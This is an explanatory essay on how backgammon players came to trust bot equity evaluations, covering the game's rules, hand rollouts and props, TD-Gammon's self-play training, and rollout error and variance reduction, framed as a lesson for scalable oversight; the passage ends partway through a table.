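# How backgammon players came to treat bot evaluations as ground truth, and what this suggests for relying on superhuman AI judges

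## Backgammon, equity, and how disputes were settled before computers

Backgammon is a board game in which two players each race fifteen checkers around a track of twenty-four points according to the roll of two dice. Some form of it has existed for thousands of years. In *History of Backgammon*, the player Chuck Bower (1999) dates the modern Western version to the 1920s, when an unknown inventor added a device for raising the stakes during a game. Luck decides many single games, and skill shows only over a long series.

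The strongest backgammon players today are computer programs, called bots. A bot assigns a number to any position, and tournament players treat that number as the standard of correct play. They use it to settle arguments about moves and to measure how well they have played. This practice developed between about 1991 and the early 2000s, among experts who had at first doubted the programs.

A bot of this kind is a superhuman judge, meaning an evaluator whose verdicts are on average more accurate than those of the best human experts, though it can still make bad mistakes in particular positions. People who work on AI safety face a similar problem when AI systems grade computer code, proofs or one another's answers, because people cannot fully check the systems' work. They call methods for supervising such systems "scalable oversight". Backgammon players faced this problem early and wrote a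 lot about it at the time, so their experience bears on the general question of when it is reasonable to treat a verdict as true if one cannot reproduce it.

### The game

The rules here follow GNU Backgammon's *Rules of the Game*, part of the manual of a free bot. This is the starting position, with the points numbered from the side of the player X:

```
 13  14  15  16  17  18 | 19  20  21  22  23  24
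 X5   .   .   .  O3   . | O5   .   .   .   .  X2

 O5   .   .   .  X3   . | X5   .   .   .   .  O2
 12  11  10   9   8   7 |  6   5   4   3   2   1
```

"X5" stands for five of X's checkers. X moves from high numbers to low, towards a home board on points 1 to 6. O moves the other way and numbers the points from the other end, so X's 24-point is O's 1-point.

Each die moves one checker by the number rolled, and the same checker may use both dice. A double counts twice, so 6-6 gives four moves of six. A checker can land anywhere except on a point that holds two or more enemy checkers. Two checkers on a point therefore form a block, and a row of blocks (a prime) can trap enemy checkers behind it. A checker alone on a point is a blot. An opposing checker that lands there hits the blot and sends it to the bar in the middle of the board. The blot's owner can't move any other checker until that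 one re-enters at the far end, in the hitter's home board. Once all fifteen of a player's checkers are home, the player starts bearing off, removing checkers from the points that match the dice. If a roll is higher than any occupied point, the player removes a checker from the highest occupied one. The first player to bear off all fifteen wins.

Players write a move as the point a checker leaves and the point it reaches, so 13/8 is a checker going from the 13-point to the 8-point. An asterisk marks a hit, and "(2)" means two checkers make the same move. Suppose X opens with a 4-2. A beginner could make a case for either of two plays. The first, 8/4, 6/4, puts two checkers on the 4-point and starts to block O's back pair. The second, 13/9, 13/11, brings down two checkers for building points later but leaves them as blots in the meantime.

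A win usually earns the stake. It earns double if the loser has borne off no checkers (a "gammon"), and triple if the loser also still has a checker on the bar or in the winner's home board (a "backgammon"). The doubling cube, invented in the 1920s, multiplies these amounts. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake. The opponent either concedes the game at the old stake (a "pass" or "drop") or plays on at the new one (a "take"). A player who takes owns the cube, and only the owner can make the next double.

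### Equity

Equity is the average number of points a player can expect to win or lose from a position, as a multiple of the current stake. It equals the sum of each possible result's value times its probability. NextGammon's *Backgammon Dictionary* defines it the same way and adds that equity is the fair price for settling the game on the spot.

Take a position in which a player wins 60% of the time and loses 40%. Of the 60 percentage points of wins, 15 are gammons; of the 40 points of losses, 10 are gammons. Leaving the rarer backgammons aside, the equity is

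(0.45 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) − (0.30 × 1) − (0.10 × 2) = +0.25.

At a stake of $10, then, the player should be equally happy to play on or to take $2.50 and stop. This figure is called the cubeless equity because it ignores any later use of the doubling cube.

Equity matters in practice because a player who is offered a double has to estimate it to decide whether to take or pass. A player who passes loses 1 point. A player who takes is playing for 2, and with a winning chance of *p*, no gammons and no further doubling, the average result is 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2. That beats −1 whenever *p* is above 25%, which corresponds to a cubeless equity of −0.50. In practice a player can take with a little less, because owning the cube has value. Kit Woolsey, a leading player and backgammon writer, put the usual break-even point at about −0.57 in the online magazine GammOnLine (2000), which works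 out at 21.5% wins if there are no gammons.

The differences experts argue about are often a tenth of a point or less, but every game is won or lost by at least a whole point. A player could make the same small mistake for years without noticing it from the scores.

### Why reading ahead does not settle it

Chess players can sometimes prove that a move wins by showing that every reply loses, but backgammon players almost never can, as Woolsey pointed out, because dice are rolled between moves. Two dice produce 21 distinct rolls: six doubles, each with a chance of 1 in 36, and fifteen mixed rolls, each 2 in 36. Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, estimated that a player can play each roll in about 20 ways in an average position, which gives roughly 400 branches for one ply, or turn of lookahead, and about 160,000 for two. Woolsey and Goulding (1982), in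 *Programming Computers to Play Backgammon*, assumed thirty or more legal plays per roll and estimated that looking ahead to a program's own next move would involve some 360,000 positions, too many for the computers of the day.

After two turns of lookahead the game is still in the middle, so a player has to estimate what each resulting position is worth before averaging the values. The calculation therefore still depends on the judgment it was supposed to replace. Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989), in *A Parallel Network That Learns Backgammon*, observed that most people and most programs looked no more than one or two plies ahead and relied on recognising patterns.

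Players could find exact answers for some endgames, but for other positions they had only opinions of varying quality. Once the two sides have passed each other and only bearing off remains, the possibilities are few enough to work through completely. Woolsey and Goulding noted in 1982 that computers could already calculate some endings exactly.

### Reputation, hand rollouts and bets

Strong players' opinions decided most questions. Bower recalls that the best ideas circulated in a few cities, such as New York, where the innovative players met, and reached everyone else through books and columns. Woolsey (2000), in *Using the Bots*, described the theories of those years as "just guesses" until bots could test them.

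Books of problems with printed answers show how unreliable this was. Prince Joli Kansil, a game inventor who ran a large club in Honolulu, published *The Backgammon Quiz Book*, a collection of 112 quizzes, in 1978. When an interviewer asked whether the answers were accurate, Kansil conceded that theory had changed markedly since 1977 and that some of them needed revision (*Prince Joli Kansil Profile*, Las Vegas Backgammon Magazine, 1981). Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, scored a backgammon program called BKG on 77 problems from an instruction book, and one version agreed with the book on 66% of them. Under this scoring, the program would have lost a mark for finding a better move than the book's. Berliner had stopped tuning the program to such problems, partly because they were contrived and partly because the books' answers were "quite often wrong".

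The more serious method was to play the position out by hand, which is called a rollout. One or more players set up the position, finished the game from there, wrote down the score and began again. The average score was an estimate of the equity. In *Simulating Positions*, the chess master Dan Heisman (1984) recommended starting one game with each of the 36 dice combinations, to even out the luck of the first roll, and playing at least three such sets, or 108 games, if the question was close. He advised players not to play for money, to look for the best play for both sides, and to be cautious with the cube, because a few games at high stakes can outweigh the rest. If they discovered along the way that one side had been following the wrong plan, they were to discard the games played that way and continue with the better plan, even if this wasted many hours of work.

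The advice about changing plans is sensible, but it also shows the weakness of the method. A rollout measures what a position is worth when played by the people rolling it out. In a back game, for example, a player defends by holding two points in the opponent's home board and waiting to hit a late shot. Players who do this badly can't learn what the position is worth by playing it a hundred times. Heisman's players also decided which results to keep after seeing them, so they could easily favour a theory they already liked. A hundred games were also too few. Woolsey said that playing 100 took several hours and that the result was far from conclusive.

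Players who would not accept each other's rollouts could bet. A prop, short for proposition, is a wager in which two players who disagree about a position play it repeatedly for money. Kleinman (1980), in *Propositions*, explained how to set one up:

- If the dispute is over two moves, the players alternate sides, and each starts with the move he or she prefers.
- If it is over a take, the player who would pass gives the other one point per game, hands over the cube at 2, and plays on. The taker comes out ahead if the position loses less than a point on average.
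- If it is over whether to double at all, they alternate sides again. One plays on without turning the cube, and the other gives it to the opponent at twice its value.

Kleinman recommended playing series of 36 games, each starting with a different roll, much as Heisman later did for rollouts. A prop had an advantage over an argument because being wrong cost money, but it was poor evidence. The person offering the bet may have played the position many times before. The stronger player may also win from the worse side, in which case, Kleinman warned, the losses prove only that the opponent is better at backgammon. Even between equal players, luck with the dice could decide the result. In a story from The Independent's *Games* column, a player named Murray played the White side of a disputed double as a prop and won a lot of money. A few nights later he played the same side against someone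 else and quickly lost 30 points. The position was easy to play for both sides, so skill explained little of the difference.

### The first computer rollouts, and the bots that followed

In July/August 1980, GAMES magazine, where Kansil was by then the backgammon editor, reprinted five of the most disputed positions from the quiz book with computer rollouts. *Reliability of robot rollouts, part I* (Bower, 1997) quotes the column. David Rothman of Hawthorne, California, had a program on a Data General machine that could play out a position 1,000 times in half an hour, about ten times as many games as a long hand rollout in a fraction of the time. Kansil admitted that the program was not a sophisticated player but considered this a minor flaw, since it played "equally poorly" for both sides.

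Bower thought the argument was very poor mathematics. A program that plays equally badly for both sides does not necessarily hurt both sides equally. If one side needs only to bring its checkers home and the other has to time a back game precisely, a weak program ruins the second plan far more often than the first, and playing another thousand games does not remove the bias. Woolsey partly accepted the argument. When two candidate moves lead to similar positions, the program tends to make similar mistakes after each, so the comparison between them can still be right. When the moves lead to very different kinds of game, or when the question is about the cube and so depends on the equity itself, there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel. The GAMES rollouts did not settle the question for Bower, and by 1997 he had run the same five positions through two later bots.

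Better rollouts needed better players, and computer programs filled that role over the next three decades. Berliner's BKG beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in a short match in July 1979, though Berliner acknowledged in *Scientific American* (1980) that the program had the better dice. Expert Backgammon, built on hand-written rules, brought rollouts to home computers. Bower dates it to the late 1980s, while Woolsey remembers it appearing shortly after a 1991 article in which Woolsey predicted trustworthy computer rollouts within five years. At the start of the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned largely by playing against itself. IBM never sold it as an analysis tool, but Fredrik Dahl's Jellyfish, from Norway, brought the same approach to market by the mid-1990s, and Olivier Egger's Snowie followed from Switzerland in 1998. Volunteers developed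 the free GNU Backgammon, which reached version 0.14 in 2004, and Xavier Dufaure de Citres released eXtreme Gammon in 2009, according to the website Backgammon Galore.

Experts were using bots to settle disputes before it was clear that the bots were better players than they were. Scott (1998), in *The Neural Net Backgammon Programs*, rated the top programs world-class but still placed one "unquestionably stronger than any human" in the future, and Bower considered the question open a year later. In November 1998 the columnist Chris Bray (1998), in *Backgammon*, described a prop at the Double Fives club over whether White should have taken a double. White lost 20 points over thirty games, demanded thirty more and lost another 25, then came back the next evening, lost again, and blamed the dice. The complaint was plausible, because with the cube on 2, turning a loss into a win moves the score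 by at least 4 points, so a dozen different results in the first sixty games would have wiped out the deficit. Bray put the position to Jellyfish. Its immediate evaluation was that the double was a borderline take, but rollouts by Jellyfish and Snowie both rated it a drop, and Bray sided with the rollouts.

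## How a neural network learned to evaluate positions

The immediate evaluation Bray got from Jellyfish came from a neural network, a long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. The formula takes a description of the board and returns an estimate of the equity. Tesauro's TD-Gammon had introduced the method a few years earlier. Tesauro wrote no rules into the program about when to hit or build a prime. Any knowledge of such things was in the weights, which were set by training.

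### From the board to a number

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes an early version of the network that represents a position as 198 numbers. Each of the twenty-four points has four numbers for White's checkers and four for Black's. The first three represent one, two and three checkers on the point, and the fourth represents any beyond three. That makes 192, and the other six cover the bar, the checkers borne off and whose turn it is. Separate numbers are useful because the effect of adding a checker depends on how many are already on the point, as when a second checker turns a blot into a block.

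The 198 inputs feed a layer of up to 40 "hidden units". Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The output units do the same with the hidden units' results. Without the hidden layer, the network could only add up fixed values, so owning a given point would always be worth the same amount. Hidden units allow a point's value to depend on the rest of the board. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro gave the example of the 7-point, which is a valuable block and a good landing spot early in the game but a liability once a player's other checkers are home.

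There are four outputs: estimates of the chance that White wins a single game, that White wins a gammon, that Black wins a single game and that Black wins a gammon. Tesauro left out triple-value backgammons because they are so rare. If the outputs are *p*₁ to *p*₄ in that order, White's equity is

*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ − *p*₃ − 2*p*₄.

Outputs of 0.45, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10 therefore give +0.25, as in the hand calculation in the previous section. The formula does not require the four outputs to add up to exactly 1, so they are only approximate probabilities.

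To choose a move, the program lists every legal play for the roll, uses the network to evaluate the position each play leaves, and picks the play with the highest equity for the side moving. The network's only input is the resulting position.

### Learning from an expert

Tesauro's earlier networks learned from people. For the one in *A Parallel Network That Learns Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski assembled 3,202 positions, and Tesauro, a strong player, scored the moves in them from −100 to +100. About 1,250 came from textbooks, and their scores mostly followed the textbook authors' opinions. Berliner had found that printed answers of this kind were quite often wrong.

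Scoring moves one at a time was also unnatural for experts. Tesauro argued in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* that experts don't think in absolute scores and find it much easier to show which move they would make. He therefore recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and trained networks to rate the chosen move above each alternative. This method led to Neurogammon, which won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London in 1989. According to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989), it was the first learning program to win a tournament.

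Tesauro and Sejnowski had already pointed out that the approach was limited, because a student who learns only from a teacher's instructions can't surpass the teacher, except perhaps in thoroughness and endurance.

### Learning from its own games

TD-Gammon started with random weights and learned by playing both sides of every game. The only outside information it received was the rules and the final result. Learning from the result was difficult because a game lasts 50 or 60 turns, and the result alone doesn't show which turns decided it.

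Tesauro dealt with this by using a rule from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, TD(λ), where TD stands for "temporal difference". The rule compares successive estimates from the same game. If the network puts White's chances at 52% on one turn and at 60% on the next, the first estimate was probably too low, and the rule changes the weights to raise it slightly. Written out, the change is

*w*ₜ₊₁ − *w*ₜ = α (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) (∇*Y*ₜ + λ∇*Y*ₜ₋₁ + λ²∇*Y*ₜ₋₂ + … + λᵗ⁻¹∇*Y*₁).

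- *w* is a weight and *t* is the number of the turn, so the left side is the change in that weight after turn *t*.
- *Y*ₜ is the network's output for the position at turn *t*. With four outputs, the program calculates a change for each and adds them together.
- α is the learning rate, a small constant that keeps any single correction small. Tesauro used 0.1.
- ∇*Y*ₜ, the gradient, measures how strongly the output for position *t* responds to a small change in the weight.
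- λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At 0 the rule corrects only the latest estimate, and at 1 it corrects all the earlier ones at full strength. Tesauro used 0.7.

On the last turn the actual result replaces *Y*ₜ₊₁.

Take one weight, currently 0.300, and one output, White's chance of winning. The network's estimates on the first three turns are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, and the gradients for turns 1 and 2 are 0.20 and 0.10. After turn 2, the difference between successive estimates is 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. The second bracket is 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.24. The weight therefore changes by

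0.1 × 0.08 × 0.24 = +0.00192,

which takes it to 0.30192. Now suppose that the game ends there and White loses, so that the result is 0, and that the gradient for turn 3 is 0.05. The difference is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60, and the bracket is 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.49 × 0.20 = 0.218. The weight falls by 0.01308, to 0.28884. The loss has more than undone the earlier increase.

The rule lowers the estimates even though White may have lost only because of one bad roll, so the program learns very little from a single game and needs enough games for good and bad luck to roughly cancel. Tesauro roughly estimated that this would take tens of thousands of games. A game's result supplies one bit of information, or two if it includes gammons, and the network had several thousand weights that each needed perhaps four to eight bits of precision. The largest of these early networks trained on 200,000 games, which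 took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

At first the play was so aimless that games lasted hundreds or thousands of turns. The untrained networks won about 1% of their games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems. Within a few thousand games, the network learned to hit blots, play safe and build points. It later learned ideas that depend on context, such as the changing value of the 7-point.

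### What the teacher's mistakes had cost

To compare the two methods, Tesauro trained a network of the same design on more than 15,000 positions with an expert's choices. On 500 test positions, this expert-taught network picked the expert's move more often than the self-taught one did. Choosing between them on that measure alone would have meant choosing the weaker player, because the self-taught network did better in actual games. It won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, compared with 59.4% for the expert-taught network, and 55% of 10,000 games between the two. It also tied with Neurogammon over another 10,000 games.

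Part of the explanation is that a network trained on an expert's moves learns the expert's mistakes as correct answers. Tesauro noted in 1995 that backgammon experts had recently given up many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously. A self-taught network has no access to those beliefs, so if a popular move loses more often than its alternatives, the network's estimate of that move falls even if textbooks recommend it.

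Imitation had another drawback. The expert-taught network learned from human play to favor blocking, which often led to back games and to positions where both sides held primes. It evaluated these positions badly. The self-taught network favored running and tactical fights, so its training included many of the positions that its style produced.

A program that learns from its own games can settle on a strategy that works only against itself, as researchers had seen in checkers and Go. Tesauro credited the dice with preventing this in backgammon, because they push games into positions that neither side would have chosen. The dice also help ensure that a small change in the position usually makes only a small change in the chance of winning, which makes that chance easier for a network to learn to estimate.

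Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, went further and attributed most of the success to the game. They dropped TD(λ). Their program made small random changes to a network's weights, played the altered copy against the original and, if the copy won clearly enough, moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair thought this worked because backgammon games stay undecided for so long that nearly every move has consequences to learn from. In their network's games, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides were still in contact. They believed that their players had roughly matched Tesauro's 1992 networks, though Tesauro partly disputed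 this. Even so, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about expecting self-play to produce an equally good judge in other fields. Tesauro's own result was easier to repeat, and Boyan (1992) confirmed it in a master's thesis the same year.

TD-Gammon also relied on human input. The 198-number version took only the positions of the checkers as input, but from version 1.0 onwards Tesauro added the hand-made features from Neurogammon. According to Pollack and Blair, these included the presence of a prime, the probability that a blot will be hit and the probability of escaping from behind a block. Tesauro reported in the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* that, after 300,000 training games, a network with these features, 80 hidden units and over 25,000 weights beat Gammontool in 73% of games and Neurogammon in nearly 60%. Self-play determined how much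 each input counted, including those that people had designed.

### Looking one roll ahead

The evaluations described so far are static, meaning that the network evaluates each position without looking ahead. Version 2.0 added lookahead. For each candidate play, the program goes through the opponent's 21 possible rolls. For each roll, it assumes the opponent makes the reply that the network rates best for the opponent, and it records the equity of the resulting position. It then averages the 21 equities, giving each mixed roll twice the weight of a double. Tesauro calls this a two-ply search because he counts the player's own move as the first ply. GNU Backgammon's term for the same search is 1-ply. With about 20 legal plays per roll, a full search evaluates about 8,400 positions, compared with 20 for a static choice.

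Suppose a play leaves a blot that the opponent can hit only with a roll containing a 4. Eleven of the 36 dice combinations contain one. If the player's equity averages −0.40 after those rolls and +0.20 after the other 25, the play is worth

(11 × −0.40 + 25 × 0.20) / 36 = +0.017.

The program has counted the risk of an immediate hit, so the network no longer has to estimate it. The −0.40 and the +0.20 are still the network's estimates, so lookahead refines its judgment without replacing it. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro rated the network's judgment without lookahead as comparable to human experts' and wrote that shallow lookahead made the program stronger than the best of them.

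### Wrong equities, right moves

TD-Gammon's equity estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more. Errors that large should have ruined its play, because the choice between good moves often depends on much smaller differences.

Tesauro had seen the same puzzle in a simpler setting in 1992, when he trained small networks on bear-offs, where exact answers exist, and compared their estimates of the winning chances with the true figures. The estimates were typically wrong by around 10%, while picking the best move usually meant telling apart chances that differed by 1% or less, but the networks still picked good moves. As training went on, their estimates kept improving, but their choice of moves peaked after some tens of thousands of games and then got worse.

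A network can choose the right move even when its estimates are inaccurate, because it only has to rank the moves correctly. Tesauro gave an example with two moves whose true winning chances are 0.846 and 0.840. Estimates of 0.842 and 0.843 are very accurate but would lead the network to pick the wrong move. It would pick the right one with estimates of 0.719 and 0.621, which are far off.

TD-Gammon was usually in the second situation because the candidate plays for a roll all start from the same position and differ by only a checker or two. The network makes nearly the same mistake about each of them, and the shared part drops out of the comparison. Here are three decisions with invented numbers:

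| Decision | Option | True equity | Network's error | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar plays | Play A | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.21 |
| | Play B | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Two very different plays | Attack | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| | Back game | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Take or pass | Take | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.52 |
| | Break-even point | −0.57 | none | −0.57 |

In the first decision, both estimates are about a tenth too high, so the network still ranks the better play higher. In the second, one play leads to an attack and the other to a back game. The network undervalues the back game, so it picks the attack and loses 0.05 of a point. Woolsey's argument about early computer rollouts was also limited to decisions where the errors for both plays were similar.

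Doubling decisions lack even this partial protection. A player who passes loses exactly one point, so the full error in the network's estimate for taking affects the decision. In the table, the correct decision is to pass, because −0.62 is below Woolsey's usual break-even point of −0.57, but the network's estimate of −0.52 leads it to take. Tesauro trained TD-Gammon without the cube and later added a doubling formula from the 1970s, which used the network's equities unadjusted. According to Scott's *The Neural Net Backgammon Programs*, Woolsey found that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in certain types of position because it underestimated how often it would lose a gammon.

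A player consulting such a program could thus have good reason to follow its choice of move while distrusting the equity printed beside it.

### Numbers without reasons

An evaluation doesn't explain why one play is better than another. Tesauro could partly interpret the weights. In the best of the early self-taught networks, one hidden unit responded mainly to the lead in the race, and another to conditions for a successful attack, such as enemy blots and enemy checkers on the bar. But knowing what one unit generally responds to is not enough to explain why the whole network prefers a particular play in a given position.

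People can supply the reasons themselves, but they may get them wrong. Tesauro and Sejnowski's expert-taught network once answered an opening 5-1 by playing a 3-2 as 13/11, 8/5. Its makers had not thought of this move, but on reflection they saw that it was much the best play. It leaves two blots, but the opponent hits either of them with a 4, so the rolls that hit them overlap and the total risk stays low. Backgammon players call this duplication. The network played as if it understood duplication, but its makers thought it more likely that it was just keeping down the total chance of being hit, which was one of the features they had given it.

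In another position, White was well behind late in the game and probably had one last chance to hit. The network scored the hit at 0.95 and a quiet play that made another home-board point at 0.98. A person can see that White has almost no chance of winning the race without the hit, so the extra point is worthless. The network had learned from many positions in which making that point was right, and a large negative score for the quiet play in this one position didn't change its preference. Tesauro and Sejnowski had to add about 20 specially made examples to change it. For both the brilliant move and this blunder, they saw only a score slightly higher than the others.

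### Strong judgment, weak technique

Woolsey analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games, using rollouts for the difficult moves, and sent Tesauro an assessment. He called the program's positional judgment "far better than mine" and its choices between bold and safe plays "nothing short of phenomenal". He found it weaker in technical positions, such as building up a home board when the opponent was no longer in the way, or bearing in against an anchor (bringing the last checkers home while the opponent still holds a point there). In such positions, a good player can often work out which rolls will cause trouble and find a better play by counting. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, likewise saw only small errors in the program's endings and its use of the cube.

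The early self-taught network learned racing rather poorly, even though positions near the end of the game are closest to the result from which it learns. It chose the expert's move in about 65% of racing test positions, well below the rate for networks that Tesauro had trained on races alone. Scott's explanation is that a network estimates probabilities that a person can calculate in these positions, and that the true values may also change less smoothly there, which would make them harder to learn. The mistakes usually made little difference, because the reasonable plays in a technical position tend to be close in value.

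Players who wanted to check the program could catch its errors in the endings by arithmetic, but they had no such calculation for the unclear middle-game positions, where Woolsey thought it had an edge over people. Tesauro expected a third ply of lookahead to remove many of the ending errors, and pointed out that backgammon writers already used three-ply analysis to explain some endgame plays.

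## How a rollout tests an evaluation

A rollout checks a bot's equity estimate by having the bot play the position out against itself many times. The average result then replaces the estimate. This can work even when the bot's equities are wrong, because a bot can play well as long as it ranks the moves correctly. *Program equity question* (Skelton, 1996), posted on a backgammon newsgroup, gives an extreme example. If a program halved every equity, it would still choose the same moves. It would put a position at −0.06 when the player was really losing 0.12 points a game, but its rollout would average about −0.12, because a rollout counts actual wins and losses.

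To compare several plays, a program goes through these steps:

1. It makes one of the plays on the board. The position this leaves is the starting point.
2. It rolls simulated dice for the side whose turn it is.
3. It makes the play that it rates highest for that side.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for alternate sides until the game ends, then records the result: 1, 2 or 3 points, positive for a win and negative for a loss.
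5. It returns to the starting point and plays again with new dice, as many times as the user has asked for.
6. It averages the results, which gives the estimated equity of the play.
7. It does the same for the other plays and picks the one with the highest average.

This version leaves out the doubling cube. Many players ran rollouts this way because it was faster, then used a formula to account for the cube.

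The mathematician Douglas Zare (2002), in *Rollouts*, used a simple equation to explain how the answer can go wrong:

final result = initial equity + net luck + net skill.

Net luck is the amount by which the dice favored one side. Net skill is the amount by which the other side lost more through its mistakes. If both average zero over the rollout, the average result equals the initial equity. When the luck has not evened out, the rollout has a sampling error, which shrinks as the bot plays more games. When the bot's mistakes hurt one side more than the other, the rollout has a systematic error, which stays the same no matter how many games the bot plays.

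### Sampling error

Single games vary widely, and the standard deviation measures how widely. Rollout figures that Bower posted in reply to Skelton imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 points a game. The standard error, which is the typical error of an average, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of games. Players often chose 1,296 games, because there are 36 × 36 combinations for the first two rolls. If the games are independent, the standard error is

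1.3 / √1,296 = 1.3 / 36 = 0.036.

About 95% of the time, the average will fall within two standard errors of its long-run value, or about 0.07 in this case. A comparison between two plays includes the errors of both rollouts. If these are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.036² + 0.036²) = 0.051.

In a rollout, one play has to finish about a tenth of a point ahead of another before luck becomes an unlikely explanation for the gap. Experts often argue about smaller differences, and running four times as many games only halves the error.

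Woolsey learned from Expert Backgammon that a rollout result can be a fluke. He recalled in GammOnLine (2000) that he first used the program to roll out all the opening plays 1,296 times each. For the 4-2, bringing down two checkers with 13/9, 13/11 came out slightly better than making the 4-point. When he then ran more than 5,000 games, making the 4-point came out considerably better. He had compared plays for every opening roll, so a fluke somewhere was likely. This one contradicted expert opinion, which gave him a reason to check it. He could more easily have missed a fluke that confirmed a popular opinion.

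Woolsey concluded that after about 10,000 games, luck would be very unlikely to reverse the result. By the same calculation, 10,000 games leave a standard error of 0.018 for the difference, enough to separate plays that are 0.04 apart. Many plays are closer than that. For a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, a program would need about 135,000 games for each play.

Bower (2001), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, tested rollouts on a race whose exact odds another program could calculate. The best play, 8/5, wins 35.22% of the time, and 9/6 wins 34.48%. Bower turned off Snowie's endgame database so that the network had to play on its own. After 360 games, 9/6 was ahead by 36.4% to 35.6%. The standard error of the difference was about 3.5 percentage points, so chance could easily have produced the 0.8-point lead. A rollout of 552,380 games gave 35.3% for 8/5 and 34.6% for 9/6, both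 within about 0.1 percentage points of the exact figures. The network was therefore playing this race well, and the mistake in the short rollout came from luck.

Very short rollouts could be worse than none. Zare rolled out one doubling decision five times, using 36 games each time. The estimated equity of doubling, if the opponent took, ranged from 0.625 to 0.955, and the verdict varied from not quite a double to a huge double. A rollout of 1,440 games gave 0.815. When a beginner called brad asked a newsgroup whether 36 games were enough, a more experienced player recommended trusting the bot's evaluation with lookahead instead. This player warned that a short rollout was more likely to favor a wrong play by accident than to show that a weak player had been right.

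### Getting more from each game

Programmers found several ways to get the same precision from fewer games. With duplicate dice, the program uses the same sequence of rolls for both plays. If a 6-6 on the third turn helps the player equally in both games, it doesn't affect the difference between their results. This works while the games remain similar. Woolsey found that duplicate dice made little difference for opening plays, because the games soon diverge and a good roll in one may be a bad roll in the other. In *A new variance reduction technique* (2009), a contributor to the GNU Backgammon mailing list suggested matching rolls by rank instead. When one game gets its fifth-best roll, the other would get its own fifth-best roll, even if the numbers differ.

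Programs can also distribute the early rolls evenly. In 36 games, each of the 36 dice combinations comes up once as the first roll, as Heisman had recommended for rollouts by hand. In 1,296 games, every pair of first and second rolls comes up once, which removes the luck of those two rolls. Jellyfish also balanced the rolls on later turns. Programs usually ignored this balancing when calculating standard errors, so the errors they reported were somewhat too large. Zare warned users not to stop such a rollout early, because the games already played might contain too many good first rolls for one side.

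Truncation saves much more time. The program stops each game after a fixed number of rolls and records its own evaluation of the position reached. This leaves fewer moves to play and fewer rolls to add luck, and Zare estimated that it sometimes cut the time by a factor of 50. But the rollout now depends partly on the evaluations it was supposed to check. If the bot overrates the positions where the games stop, the average will be too high, and the reported standard error will not reflect this bias. Bower made this point about a truncated rollout with a very small standard error.

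The GNU Backgammon manual gives two reasons why truncating a rollout may do little damage. The games stop in different positions, so some of the evaluation errors cancel, and two similar plays tend to share the errors that remain. The second reason does not apply to deciding whether to take a double, which depends on the equity itself. Zare advised against truncating rollouts of such decisions after a fixed number of moves. The exception is a bear-off position that the program can look up in a database of exact answers, where stopping saves time without adding an evaluation error.

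### Subtracting the luck

The most effective method was variance reduction, which Dahl introduced in Jellyfish 2.0 in early 1996. The program estimates how lucky each roll was, adds up these estimates over the game, and subtracts the total from the result. A player who wins after several excellent rolls gets less credit than one who wins with average dice.

Dahl at first kept the details secret for commercial reasons, and many players distrusted the method. Because it uses the bot's evaluations to estimate luck, Rob Maier asked, "aren't we doing the rollouts because we don't really trust their evaluations?" David Montgomery's *Variance Reduction* (2000) quotes this objection and explains why poor evaluations do not bias the result.

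Suppose a player is about to roll. For each of the 36 dice combinations, the program finds the play it would make and evaluates the position after it. Call these evaluations *V*₁ to *V*₃₆, all from the same side's point of view. Their average is

*A* = (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*₃₆) / 36.

If the dice then produce combination number *r*, the estimated luck is *V*ᵣ − *A*. With fair dice, all 36 combinations are equally likely, so the average estimated luck is

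[(*V*₁ − *A*) + (*V*₂ − *A*) + … + (*V*₃₆ − *A*)] / 36 = *A* − *A* = 0.

The estimated luck of a roll averages zero for any set of 36 numbers, however bad the evaluator that produced them. This holds on every turn, whatever has happened earlier in the game, so the total estimated luck also averages zero. Subtracting it from the results therefore doesn't change their long-run average.

The quality of the evaluations does affect the precision:

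variance of adjusted result = variance of result + variance of estimated luck − 2 × covariance.

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance here measures how closely the estimated luck and the result rise and fall together. If the bot estimates reasonably well which rolls are good, the covariance is large and the adjusted results vary less. If its estimates are unrelated to the results, they only add noise.

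Montgomery demonstrated this with a bear-off in which Blue wins at once by rolling a double. Otherwise, White gets one roll and wins three times out of four. Blue's exact winning chance is 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%. With perfect evaluations, Blue's luck is +62.5 points for a double and −12.5 for any other roll. On White's roll, Blue's luck is +75 if White fails and −25 if White succeeds. Montgomery also tried a set of rough, invented values (+50, −10, +45 and −15) and a set with the perfect values reversed, so that every good roll counted as bad. The table shows the adjusted result of each possible game, in percentage points, with the averages and standard deviations that follow from them:

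| Game | Chance | Unadjusted | Perfect luck values | Rough values | Reversed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rolls a double and wins | 4/24 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 | 162.5 |
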